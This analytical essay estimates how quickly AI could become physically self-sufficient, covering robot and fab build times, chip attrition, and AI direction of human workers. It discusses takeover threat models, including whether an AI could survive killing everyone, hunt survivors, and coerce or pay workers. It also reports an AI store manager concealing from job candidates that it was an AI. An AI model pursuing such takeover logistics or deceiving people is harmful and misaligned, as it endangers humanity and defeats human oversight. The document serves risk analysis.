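One way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to compare what they produce with what they are worth. In 2022 US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they owned. If everything they made were more buildings and equipment, their stock would double in about 2.1 years (1/0.48). Forethought thinks that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robot labor. It also assumes that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

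The result depends mostly on that last assumption, since without it the answer stays at about two years. The calculation also leaves out power plants and pipelines, which need much more equipment than a typical factory for each dollar of output. Including them would slow the doubling.

The other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do three times as much work by running around the clock, and that expert direction would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

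But that price applies only if the factory already exists. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years and the robots have to build a new one every year, the factory adds ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Building very quickly also costs more. For these reasons, Forethought raises its estimate to one or two years, then cuts it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of the price.

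The payback method seems weaker because a wage measures what work is worth to an employer who already has the tools, materials and customers. Forethought also gives this method less weight. It ends its appendix more cautiously than its headline figure suggests, with initial doubling times "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades." Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times, so doubling every few years isn't extraordinary for a product in high demand.

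Later doublings could be faster as experience made robots cheaper to produce. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Suppose it doubled after every three, and the first doubling took a year. The population would grow about a thousandfold in 5.4 years, instead of ten years at a constant rate. But the first three doublings would take three years either way, so this speedup would do little to shorten the early part of the gap.

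### What US industry data imply

Binder reaches a similar answer with much more detailed data. He uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes everything it uses. Today's economy can't grow that way because it can't manufacture workers, but an economy with robot workers could.

For example, an imaginary economy with only one product has 100 tons of machines, which make 160 tons of goods a year. Of these, 80 tons are used up as materials and fuel, and 10 tons replace worn-out machines. The other 70 tons become new machines, so the economy grows at a rate *g* of 70% a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or 0.69/0.70, which is about a year.

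A real economy has many products, and each industry uses a different mix of them. Let *x*ⱼ be the yearly output of industry *j*. To make one unit, the industry uses up *a*ᵢⱼ units of good *i* and needs buildings and machines that contain *k*ᵢⱼ units of it. If equipment wears out at rate *δ*, the economy can grow at rate *g* only if, for every good *i*,

*x*ᵢ ≥ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + (*g* + *δ*) Σⱼ *k*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

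The left side is the supply of the good. The right side is the amount of it that all industries use up, plus the amount they need to replace and expand their equipment. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of outputs satisfies all these conditions.

Binder applies von Neumann's method to US government tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive would hardly change this. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

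This is much faster than today's growth because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

However, this growth rate is for an economy in which robots already run every industry, and it doesn't measure how long it would take to get there.

Binder's model of the transition is more useful for estimating the gap. It uses 71 broader sectors and starts from today's economy on the day AI becomes able to do all human mental work. In the model, total production then takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

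Some economists expect far slower change. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are improving explosively, but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.5%, an economy takes almost 16 years to double.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Moll and Imas forecast gross domestic product (GDP), while Binder counts physical goods and doesn't try to convert them to GDP, because automation would make them so cheap. A small robot industry could also grow very fast without changing national figures much. If it began as 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year, after five years it would be only about 3% of the economy's original size. AI could therefore come close to self-sufficiency while overall growth looked fairly ordinary.

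### From 16,000 humanoids to 10 million a year

Denain and Rivière start from existing factories and parts, with ordinary people managing the expansion. About 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, after production had been doubling every six months. They warn that this trend is unreliable because the numbers are tiny and many buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of gear reducers limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, which serve different joints, and the world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand for robots suddenly soared, supply might grow 10- to 30-fold.

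They then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would go into building factories. They think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The Second World War shows how fast factories can expand, but also how long a new industry can take to build. Annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become a large industry, even with huge government spending.

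How long it would take to reach 10 million humanoids a year depends mostly on the doubling time. Going from 16,000 to 10 million is a 625-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 million a year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 years | 2030 |
| 9 months | 7 years | 2032 |
| 12 months | 9.3 years | 2034 |

If 10 million robots working long hours could replace the 30 million people whose work might sustain today's AI, the fleet would be large enough at about the same time. If output doubles every year, the total number of robots ever made is about 1.4 times the current yearly output, without subtracting those that have worn out.

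The same arithmetic makes Lee's 10 to 20 years look reasonable. If production doubled every year from its 2025 level, the world would have made 100 million humanoids after about 12 years and a billion after about 15. Lee also agreed with Cotra that production growth is fairly predictable once it is under way. They disagree more about how many bodies an AI civilization would need and when useful robots will arrive, which is when this growth could really begin.

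Past trends support Lee on when it could begin. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

Forty years may be much too long if AI changes the trend. Engineers used to program every movement of an industrial arm, at great expense, and AI could remove much of that cost. Chinese companies already sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does. If an AI had no people to hire, it wouldn't matter whether robots were cheaper than people. But while people are still available to hire, companies are unlikely to build millions of robots for it unless the robots are worth buying.

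### Which takes longest to build?

Robots also need power plants, fabs and materials. Some of these take much longer to build than a robot factory.

| What has to be built | Usual time today | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factory in China | 10–12 months, or 6–9 at best | Setting up the production line |
| Robot factory in the West | 2 years or more, or 6–10 months in a converted car plant | Construction and equipment |
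| Solar farm | 1–2 years | Permits and the grid connection |
| Large gas plant | 5 years or more for some new buyers | Waiting for a turbine |
| Nuclear reactor | 5 years to more than 10 | Construction and licensing |
| Leading fab | About 4 years | Construction, installing machines, tuning the process |
| Mine | Often more than 10 years from discovery | Exploration, permits, financing |

The robot factory figures come from Denain and Rivière. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in only eight months. The fab figure is the time between TSMC's decision to build in Arizona and high-volume production there.

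If an AI could start all these projects on the same day, it would have to wait for the slowest essential one. It might not have to wait for mines, since it could melt down scrap metal, and it could build solar farms instead of waiting for gas turbines. Apart from the robots, the longest wait would then be for the fab, which would take about four years. If robot production doubled every six months, the robots would take 4.6 years, and speeding up production further would soon stop helping because the fab wouldn't be ready. If production doubled every 12 months, the robots would cause the delay.

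When one project can't start until another finishes, their times add up. Suppose new fabs needed more lithography machines than the existing suppliers could make. If expanding the suppliers took three years and work on the fab then took four, the wait would be seven years. An AI that took over existing fabs could avoid this wait at first and would need new fabs only to grow.

Construction delays also slow every later round of growth. Suppose an economy would double every year if new equipment could start work immediately. If the equipment starts *L* years late, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = 0.69*e*^(−*gL*).

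| Delay before new equipment works | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 years | 2.7 years |

Binder's "well under two years" is about what we would expect from an average delay of a year or so. Even if everything took as long to build as a fab, growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards. So build times are a good reason to expect a gap of several years, but not Lee's 50 years.

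### Would the last few tasks take decades?

Jobs that machines can almost do are a better reason to expect a gap of decades. Binder's 20-fold growth, with people still doing one task in 20, would take 4.3 years at one doubling a year. He thinks we would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

Binder's argument requires people to move to the remaining jobs. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users assume either that everyone who loses a job to AI moves to the work that remains or that they all stop working for good. If a fraction *m* of these workers moves, the labor available for the last of 20 tasks grows to 1 + 19*m* times its original size. That is 20 times if everyone moves, 10.5 times if half do and 2.9 times if a tenth do.

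Lee's scattered jobs are a reason to expect a low value of *m*. A laid-off office worker in Ohio may not be willing or able to work in a distant mine, climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings. Very high wages would persuade some people to move, but training and moving them would still take time.

Lee's point about costs seems stronger. For most factory tasks, he says, a simple robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work if a person brings it a box of parts. Paying that person is cheaper than buying a humanoid to carry the box, so a company builds more of the simple robots and hires more people to carry boxes. Output could grow for years this way while AI depended on people as much as ever.

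But a boom would make this arrangement more expensive. As production approached 20 times its original level, companies would run short of people to carry boxes and would have to pay them more, until a robot that could do the job was worth developing. People could therefore keep doing the last few tasks for decades if the economy grew slowly, but fast growth would give companies a much stronger reason to automate them.

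The historical record gives little reason to expect a quick finish. Anthropic found that over roughly the past 50 years, robots became able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the remaining quarter of physical tasks would halve only every 34 years. Lee also points to Waymo, whose self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

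The general-purpose robots that Cotra expects could break this trend, and the 2% figure would then be a poor guide to the future. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be a small step toward general-purpose robots.

### An argument about Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence, set off a similar argument between its authors and readers. One reader listed the assumptions behind the proposal's fast industrial growth, including steady investment, enough electricity and chips, and robots that could reliably build and run power plants, fabs and mines.

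The plan's authors agreed that electricity and chips limit growth, but didn't think they limit it enough to rule out the scenario's growth rates. They also argued that progress in robots and progress in AI research go together, so anyone who thinks AI companies are close to automating AI research should also think they are probably close to having robots that can run heavy industry.

Another reader, with long experience of industrial sites, rejected that last step. The reader wrote that even "basic" factory jobs often need a specialist, that folding sheet metal is brutally difficult for machine learning, and that permits and supplies would add more delays. In this reader's view, getting factories to build themselves would take years even on extremely aggressive assumptions, and a large robotics company founded today might not mature until about 2040.

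This reader's examples of slow industrial companies are not very convincing. SpaceX took more than 20 years to go public, but a company can build things quickly and still choose to stay private. The point about specialist skills is stronger. AI research sped up a great deal in 2026, while robots still had trouble handling cables, working in cluttered shops and using their hands. Robotics may catch up later, as the authors expect, but so far it is far behind AI research.

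### Would investors pay for it?

Companies would have to pay for much of the early work before robots earned much money. For example, a company that invests in an expensive new fab may wait years to sell the first chip made there. One reader of Plan A noted a projection that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. A company in that position has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace.

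Selling shares became less attractive in the fall. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that the main US index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about financing and about returns on AI spending.

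Plan A treats a funding collapse as possible but unlikely, because it forecasts that AI companies' revenue will keep growing very fast as AI takes over office work. If funding does collapse, the gap would probably grow by years rather than decades. A two-year halt in building robot factories would add about two years. If tighter budgets lengthened the doubling time of robot production from nine months to 12, reaching 10 million robots a year would take 2.3 years longer.

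A slump would do the most harm before robots became profitable, while their makers still depended on investors. If a robot could pay for itself within a year, its owner could use the profits to buy the next one, and a fall in share prices would matter much less.

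## Could AI survive without rebuilding the whole supply chain?

An AI might survive without people long before machines could run all four tiers. The world already contains millions of AI chips, along with solar panels that need little maintenance. If an AI needed only a small part of this hardware, it could run on what people left behind while it learned to make more. Whether this would work depends mostly on how much computing power a capable AI needs and how good its first robots are. The AI might also shorten the supply chain by making simpler chips, or replace it with a new technology, though nobody knows how long that would take to develop.

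### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that both sides can lose a conflict and that the AI would probably doom itself too. Power plants and chip factories need people, and the group estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years.

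AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to do everything itself, but says the AI couldn't be confident of that without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, because very few people can run a fab even though most have good hands.

AI Impacts thinks people would notice if an AI practiced running the supply chain before trying to survive without them, since a chip factory is much harder to hide than a bad intention. This argument is weak if companies automate chip factories and power plants for profit, as Cotra expects, because the AI could then practice openly and with its owners' approval.

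The AI might also force or persuade skilled people to work for it, but AI Impacts doubts that it could win over everyone it needed in so many countries. AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't care about surviving. It argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power and kill people, but it doesn't rule out such an attack, because some humans commit murder-suicide.

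According to The Sociable, the think tank RAND similarly found in 2025 that AI could threaten human extinction only if it met several conditions, including being able to operate without human maintainers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control would be in no hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. The need for human maintainers therefore gives an AI a reason to delay killing everyone, but it doesn't protect people permanently.

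One reader of the AI Impacts post thought the interesting question was how long an AI would have to wait. The reader complained that the post overstated the difficulties because it left out the perspective of an AI that wanted to solve them.

### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, imagined a scenario in a 2025 discussion of his "Foom and Doom" posts about sudden AI progress. Everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving one brain-like AI about as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots bring back another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts.

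Byrnes sees no reason for this to break down soon. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and he cites reports of GPUs lasting for decades. An AI that couldn't replace its GPUs would keep them cool and free of dust. The robots could repair each other, and Byrnes thinks they wouldn't have to be very good. Students have built $20,000 fingerless robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under human control. Learning to make new chips would take a long time, but he thinks the AI would have as long as it needed.

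The critic he was answering had said that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. The critic then replied that power would fail first, with the grid collapsing within days and the AI losing all electricity within two weeks. The critic cited two Reddit comments as evidence, one from a forum on surviving zombies.

Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a skilled electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels. The critic had missed this part of the example and agreed that such an AI could slowly and painfully rebuild its supply chains.

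Byrnes seems right about power, since solar panels with batteries can run unattended for years. But one panel wouldn't be enough. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per NVIDIA H100 equivalent. Running one H100 day and night would take about nine panels of the size in EIA's model solar farm. The battery of an abandoned electric car could easily store the roughly 9 kilowatt-hours needed for a 14-hour night.

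The robots are a bigger worry. If each of the two were broken on one day in 20, and they broke down independently, both would be broken at once about one day a year, with no working robot left to repair them. With three robots, all would be broken at once only about one day in 22 years, so the AI would be in most danger before it built its third. Byrnes says that a real AI would probably start with many robots in different places. But rebuilding a worn joint is much harder than making coffee. In a similar debate, another participant thought that even someone with 10,000 robots would find it hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs.

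Byrnes's example also assumes that nobody is left to fight back. A single survivor with a hammer could destroy an AI that had only one chip. The Sociable reports that in RAND's pandemic scenario, the AI would still have to find and kill isolated groups of people. A small AI would have to hide from these survivors or hunt them with the same few robots it needed for repairs.

The most important assumption is that one chip is enough to run a human-level AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that such an AI would need at most 10¹⁴ operations per second, about what one RTX 4090 gaming GPU can do. He bases this on how many signals brain cells exchange each second. A commenter objected that GPUs run neural circuits very differently from brains, so counting operations could be misleading. A forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the requirement orders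 of magnitude higher.

Byrnes expects this efficiency from a new kind of AI that learns as brains do, and he doubts that language models will ever achieve it. One copy of a large language model may need many GPUs. The smallest useful setup might be a whole liquid-cooled rack, which two clumsy robots would struggle to maintain.

The exchange therefore shows only that an AI with very small needs could survive the loss of the grid, which is less than the critic's concession suggests. This means killing everyone wouldn't always be suicide for an AI, but it leaves open whether an AI like today's could survive the same way.

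### How long would the existing chips last?

The AI wouldn't quite have all the time in the world, because its chips would keep failing. Suppose it starts with *N*₀ chips and loses them at a steady yearly rate *f*. After *t* years it has

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀*e*^(−*ft*)

At an illustrative loss of 9% a year, half the chips would be left after 7.7 years.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. That total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that it would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. Growth between those two rates would bring it to roughly 35 to 45 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. This is far short of the "hundreds of millions" of GPUs that Byrnes thought the AI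 could find in big data centers, though home gaming computers would add many more.

The table starts from the lower figure of 15 million and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip.

| Loss per year (*f*) | Half left after | 1 million left after | 10,000 left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 90 years | 244 years |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 30 years | 81 years |
| 17%, for an average life of six years | 4 years | 16 years | 44 years |
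| 60%, close to the worst rate in AI clusters | 1.2 years | 4.5 years | 12 years |

The number of chips each AI needs matters as much as the failure rate. With 9% of chips failing each year, 10,000 AIs could last 81 years if each needed one chip, but only 30 years if each needed 100. If each needed 10,000, they would need 100 million chips in total, more than exist today.

The longest times in the table are probably too optimistic for chips in constant use, which should fail more often as they age. But an AI that needed only 10,000 chips could keep the rest switched off in a cool, dry place. The commentator who said AIs could start from one working site also thinks that unused chips last for decades and that billions of processors might still work after a century with mild repairs. Today's accelerators are too new for anyone to have tested whether they last that long.

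Finding the chips should be fairly easy. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of it is in large data centers, so the robots would have fewer places to search.

Better software could make up for some of the failed chips. If the AI found ways to run twice as many copies of itself on the same hardware every 7.7 years, its population would hold steady while 9% of its chips failed each year. Software has recently improved much faster than that, but Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually.

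By Cotra's definition, an AI running on old chips is self-sufficient only if it can start making new ones before the old ones run out. If 9% of chips failed each year, the last of 15 million would fail after about 180 years. Before conceding the point about solar power, the critic had guessed that AIs cut off from modern industry would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. If that guess were right, the chips would run out first. If the AI needed only 30 years, it would still have about a million chips.

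### Could an AI make simpler chips?

Byrnes thinks an AI could manage with a much simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs low. Instead of EUV lithography, it could use a beam of electrons to draw each pattern directly on the wafer. Byrnes says electron-beam machines can draw finer details than EUV machines and are vastly easier to build. But they are so slow that matching a modern fab might take millions of them, in warehouses covering square kilometers. No company would pay for that, but an AI with no competitors might accept the expense.

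A small AI population might need only hundreds of machines rather than millions. Suppose a machine draws a billion points per second, each 10 nanometers wide. It would take about eight days to cover a 300-millimeter wafer once, or a little over a year to draw 50 layers. A population with 10,000 chips that lost 9% a year would need 900 replacements. If each wafer gave 27 good chips, as in the earlier example of large processors, the AI would need about 33 wafers a year and about 40 machines to make them. Memory and other chips might raise this to about 400 machines.

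Electron beams, however, would replace only one kind of machine. The AI would still need pure silicon, clean gases, etching equipment and fresh resist that reacts to electrons. Making these in small amounts should be easier than running today's plants, since a laboratory could purify enough chemicals for 33 wafers. But the AI would have to get hundreds of steps right with very few wafers to practice on.

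AI could also make older kinds of chips, which have larger features and don't need EUV lithography, but it would need many more of them. If an older chip did a hundredth as much work for the same power, an AI that could run on one H100 would need 100 older chips and about 900 solar panels. Ten thousand such AIs would need a million chips and about 18 solar farms the size of EIA's model. They would also have to replace 90,000 chips a year instead of 900. Older chips therefore make sense for robots and power equipment, but using them to run the AI itself would save much less effort.

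A plan for industry on the Moon, described by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, gives some idea of the order in which an AI might rebuild the supply chain. It has six generations of equipment, each able to make more than the last. The first makes gases, water, crude metals, ceramics and solar cells. Plastics and rubber come later, and only the sixth makes all its own electronics. The estimated time to reach the sixth is just a few decades.

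An AI on Earth would have big advantages over a lunar factory, including air, water and plentiful scrap. If it followed the lunar plan's order, it could replace its solar panels long before its chips. It could also wait a few decades for new chips if it needed a million or fewer and lost no more than 9% a year. But the lunar plan is only a proposal, and people could presumably help the factory when something went wrong.

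### Could a new technology replace the chain?

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. In their debate, she and Lee discussed a second route, in which superintelligent AIs direct people and robots in laboratory research that might produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might come before capable humanoids. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AIs could eventually run inside something like bacteria, made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

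Living cells are attractive because they already come close to full closure. They make their own parts from simple chemicals, without a mine or a fab. They can also multiply fast. A machine that weighed a trillionth of a gram and doubled every three hours could multiply into a ton of machines in about a week, given enough food and energy. A robot factory that doubled every year would take 60 years to grow by the same factor.

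Byrnes similarly suggests that because brains exist, it must be possible to grow computing devices that assemble themselves, perhaps in vats that robots look after. This is a good argument that such devices are possible, but it doesn't help us estimate how soon an AI could invent them. An ordinary brain also takes years to learn, and nobody knows how to copy an AI's knowledge into living tissue.

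Lee doubts that this would happen quickly. He points out that airplanes are in some ways much more sophisticated than birds, but that engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a bird. A hand that heals itself may be just as hard to copy. He thinks a smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but that it might need a completely different kind of technology and decades to develop it.

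His comparison also supports Cotra a little, because people learned to fly without building a bird. An AI wouldn't need to copy a human hand or brain if some simpler machine could reproduce and compute. The two mainly disagree about how quickly AIs far smarter than people could discover radically new technology, and nobody has direct evidence about that. Byrnes's critic expected that developing any technology that removed the need for long supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments. This seems a reasonable minimum, since even a brilliant AI would have to wait for cells to grow and test designs to learn why they failed.

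## Could AI rely on human workers instead of robots?

Today's AI relies on human workers for nearly all its physical upkeep, and an AI that took control wouldn't have to replace them right away. Billions of people already exist, and their hands last far longer than a robot's. An AI's instructions might let people with little training do many jobs that now need experts. But unless robots did most of the work, an AI would probably need at least hundreds of thousands of people, more likely millions, and that many would be hard to control.

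An AI that needs people isn't self-sufficient by Cotra's definition. But she told Lee that weaker milestones, such as needing only a few people, would probably matter more for policy. She also writes on Planned Obsolescence that AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing what they need.

### Paid, willing and coerced workers

Many people might work for an AI because it paid them, and they might not know or care that an AI was in charge. If an AI gained control of a company, the staff could go on doing the same work for the same wages. In the *AI 2027* scenario, people similarly take well-paid jobs in the economic zones. People would keep working only as long as their wages could buy something, so the AI would have to keep farms, shops and banks running too.

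Other people might help an AI knowingly, because they agreed with its aims or expected to do well under its rule. The AI could trust them with more, but they would also know enough to expose it. Coerced workers might know just as much, and they would have a strong reason to expose the AI or to do their work badly.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that software could be dangerous without a body, which some people doubt. He compared AIs to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. We would worry about those people even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth. AIs in the same position could earn money, operate machines remotely and win human allies.

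Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AIs to be smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He also expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because that work is profitable, so hostile AIs might only have to behave well and wait.

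This is a good argument that AIs could get some human help, but a weaker one that they could get enough, because Karnofsky is mainly asking who would win a conflict. A few hundred allies might make a big difference in a struggle for control, but they couldn't run the world's chip factories afterward.

### AI agents that already hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks the agents can't do, and advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes some of the jobs. Someone in Budapest earned $70 by standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," but the listing came from an artist trying out the site. Another listing, which gave no reason for the task, paid someone in Porto €9 to walk in circles outside City Hall for ten minutes and film it.

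AI agents don't seem to be doing much of the hiring yet. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings collected on one day in May. Only 72 had a label linking them to an agent or bot, and those came from 20 displayed names. About half of the listings called for physical action, and requesters had already canceled 404 of the 779.

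The labels may be wrong, however. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of 303 listings in February had arrived through channels meant for software, yet the site labeled all 99 "human." People can use those channels too, so an AI didn't necessarily write the listings. Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them, but the 303 listings still drew about 51,000 applications, and half of them drew at least 29 each.

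RentAHuman is therefore weak evidence that AIs employ many people. It is fairly good evidence that many people will take a small job without knowing who wants it done or why, but it is much less clear whether they would do skilled work on those terms for months.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has given them regular employees. SFist (2026) reports that the company leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and told an agent named Luna to open a store there for less than $100,000. Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna chose not to tell some candidates it was an AI when it thought this would put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

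Luna has not been a very good manager. It got the store ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People reviewed the recommendation, made the final decision and carried out the dismissal (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

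Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm, where the staff have caught some of the manager's mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account, in which the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, people talked an AI shopkeeper into giving them discounts and a free tungsten cube.

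These AI managers needed their workers' common sense as well as their physical labor. A barista who only followed instructions would have put the eggs in the oven, and a similar mistake in a fab could ruin months of work. But better models should make fewer such mistakes. Andon Labs developed Luna with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of December 2026.

### Could AI turn novices into technicians?

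In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) expects AI to change physical work mainly by telling people what to do, long before robots can do the same jobs. Drivers already work this way when they follow a navigation app. The app has the map and traffic data, and the driver steers and watches for pedestrians.

Kaufman, a programmer, recently got a music app into Apple's Mac App Store with help from an AI coding agent. The agent worked out what Apple required, changed the app and told him which buttons to click. He recorded a demonstration video and registered as a developer, because the agent couldn't. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt, and Kaufman made no effort to learn how the process worked.

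He thinks the same method would suit physical jobs that involve fairly simple movements, don't require split-second reactions, and pay mainly for knowledge. He argues that most people could do most of an electrician's work with an expert watching and guiding them, and that apprentices already learn this way. He expects heating and cooling technicians to come first, because they typically don't need a license, followed by electricians and, much later, surgeons.

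That order would suit an AI well, since few things shut down a data center faster than a cooling failure. Human helpers would also have the sense of touch that humanoid robots lack, so they could tell the AI whether a connector had clicked into place. But Kaufman's example took place mostly on a computer, where a wrong click rarely breaks anything. An AI also can't explain what it doesn't know, and fab workers have never written down much of their knowledge.

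Forethought estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise the world's physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain before robots take over the work. It reaches this figure by multiplying three rough guesses and rounding down.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
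| Better-run companies | 3 times | Top companies are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People move to physical work as AI takes over office jobs |
| Total | 12 times, rounded down to 10 | |

Readers have criticized the first and last of these figures. Some think the first is too low because the best workers may be much further ahead of the average than a bell curve would suggest. The usual reply is that studies of measured output mostly find a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work. The last figure looks too high because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce wouldn't double even if every office worker switched. Many office workers would also rather live on unemployment benefits than switch.

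The figure for better-run companies may be the weakest. Top companies often have newer machines and better products, which an AI couldn't provide just by giving instructions. They may also have better workers, in which case the estimate counts the same advantage twice.

Even if Forethought is right about all three, AI direction wouldn't cut the number of people an AI needs by a factor of ten, because the last doubling comes from adding workers. Output per worker would rise only sixfold, so a job that takes six million people today would still take a million.

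### How many people would an AI need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She told Lee that it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or defectors could be enough to keep an AI running after a takeover.

Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces might sustain an AI long before robots could do it alone. Lee agreed that AI could direct people this way long before then, but he hoped they wouldn't put up with it and thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra then explained that she was imagining millions of robots as well, with people doing only the remaining odd jobs. Lee still thought thousands would be too few for such scattered jobs, but he wasn't sure whether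 it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Spreading work across many sites greatly increases the number of people needed. ASML, for example, has 5,100 suppliers. If each had a single site that needed just one person present at all times, covering a full week would take four people per site, or about 20,000 in total. An AI could reduce this number by closing or combining sites, or by moving people between them, since many faults can wait a day. But getting down to a thousand people would require a much simpler supply chain or robots that hardly ever needed help.

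We can very roughly count the people who sustain AI today. We assume AI chips draw 30 gigawatts, about what 40 million H100 equivalents would draw at 0.7 kilowatts each.

| Tier | Assumptions | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center maintenance | 55 repairs per megawatt per year, at five hours each, then ten times as many people for cooling, generators, refits and other work | 40,000 |
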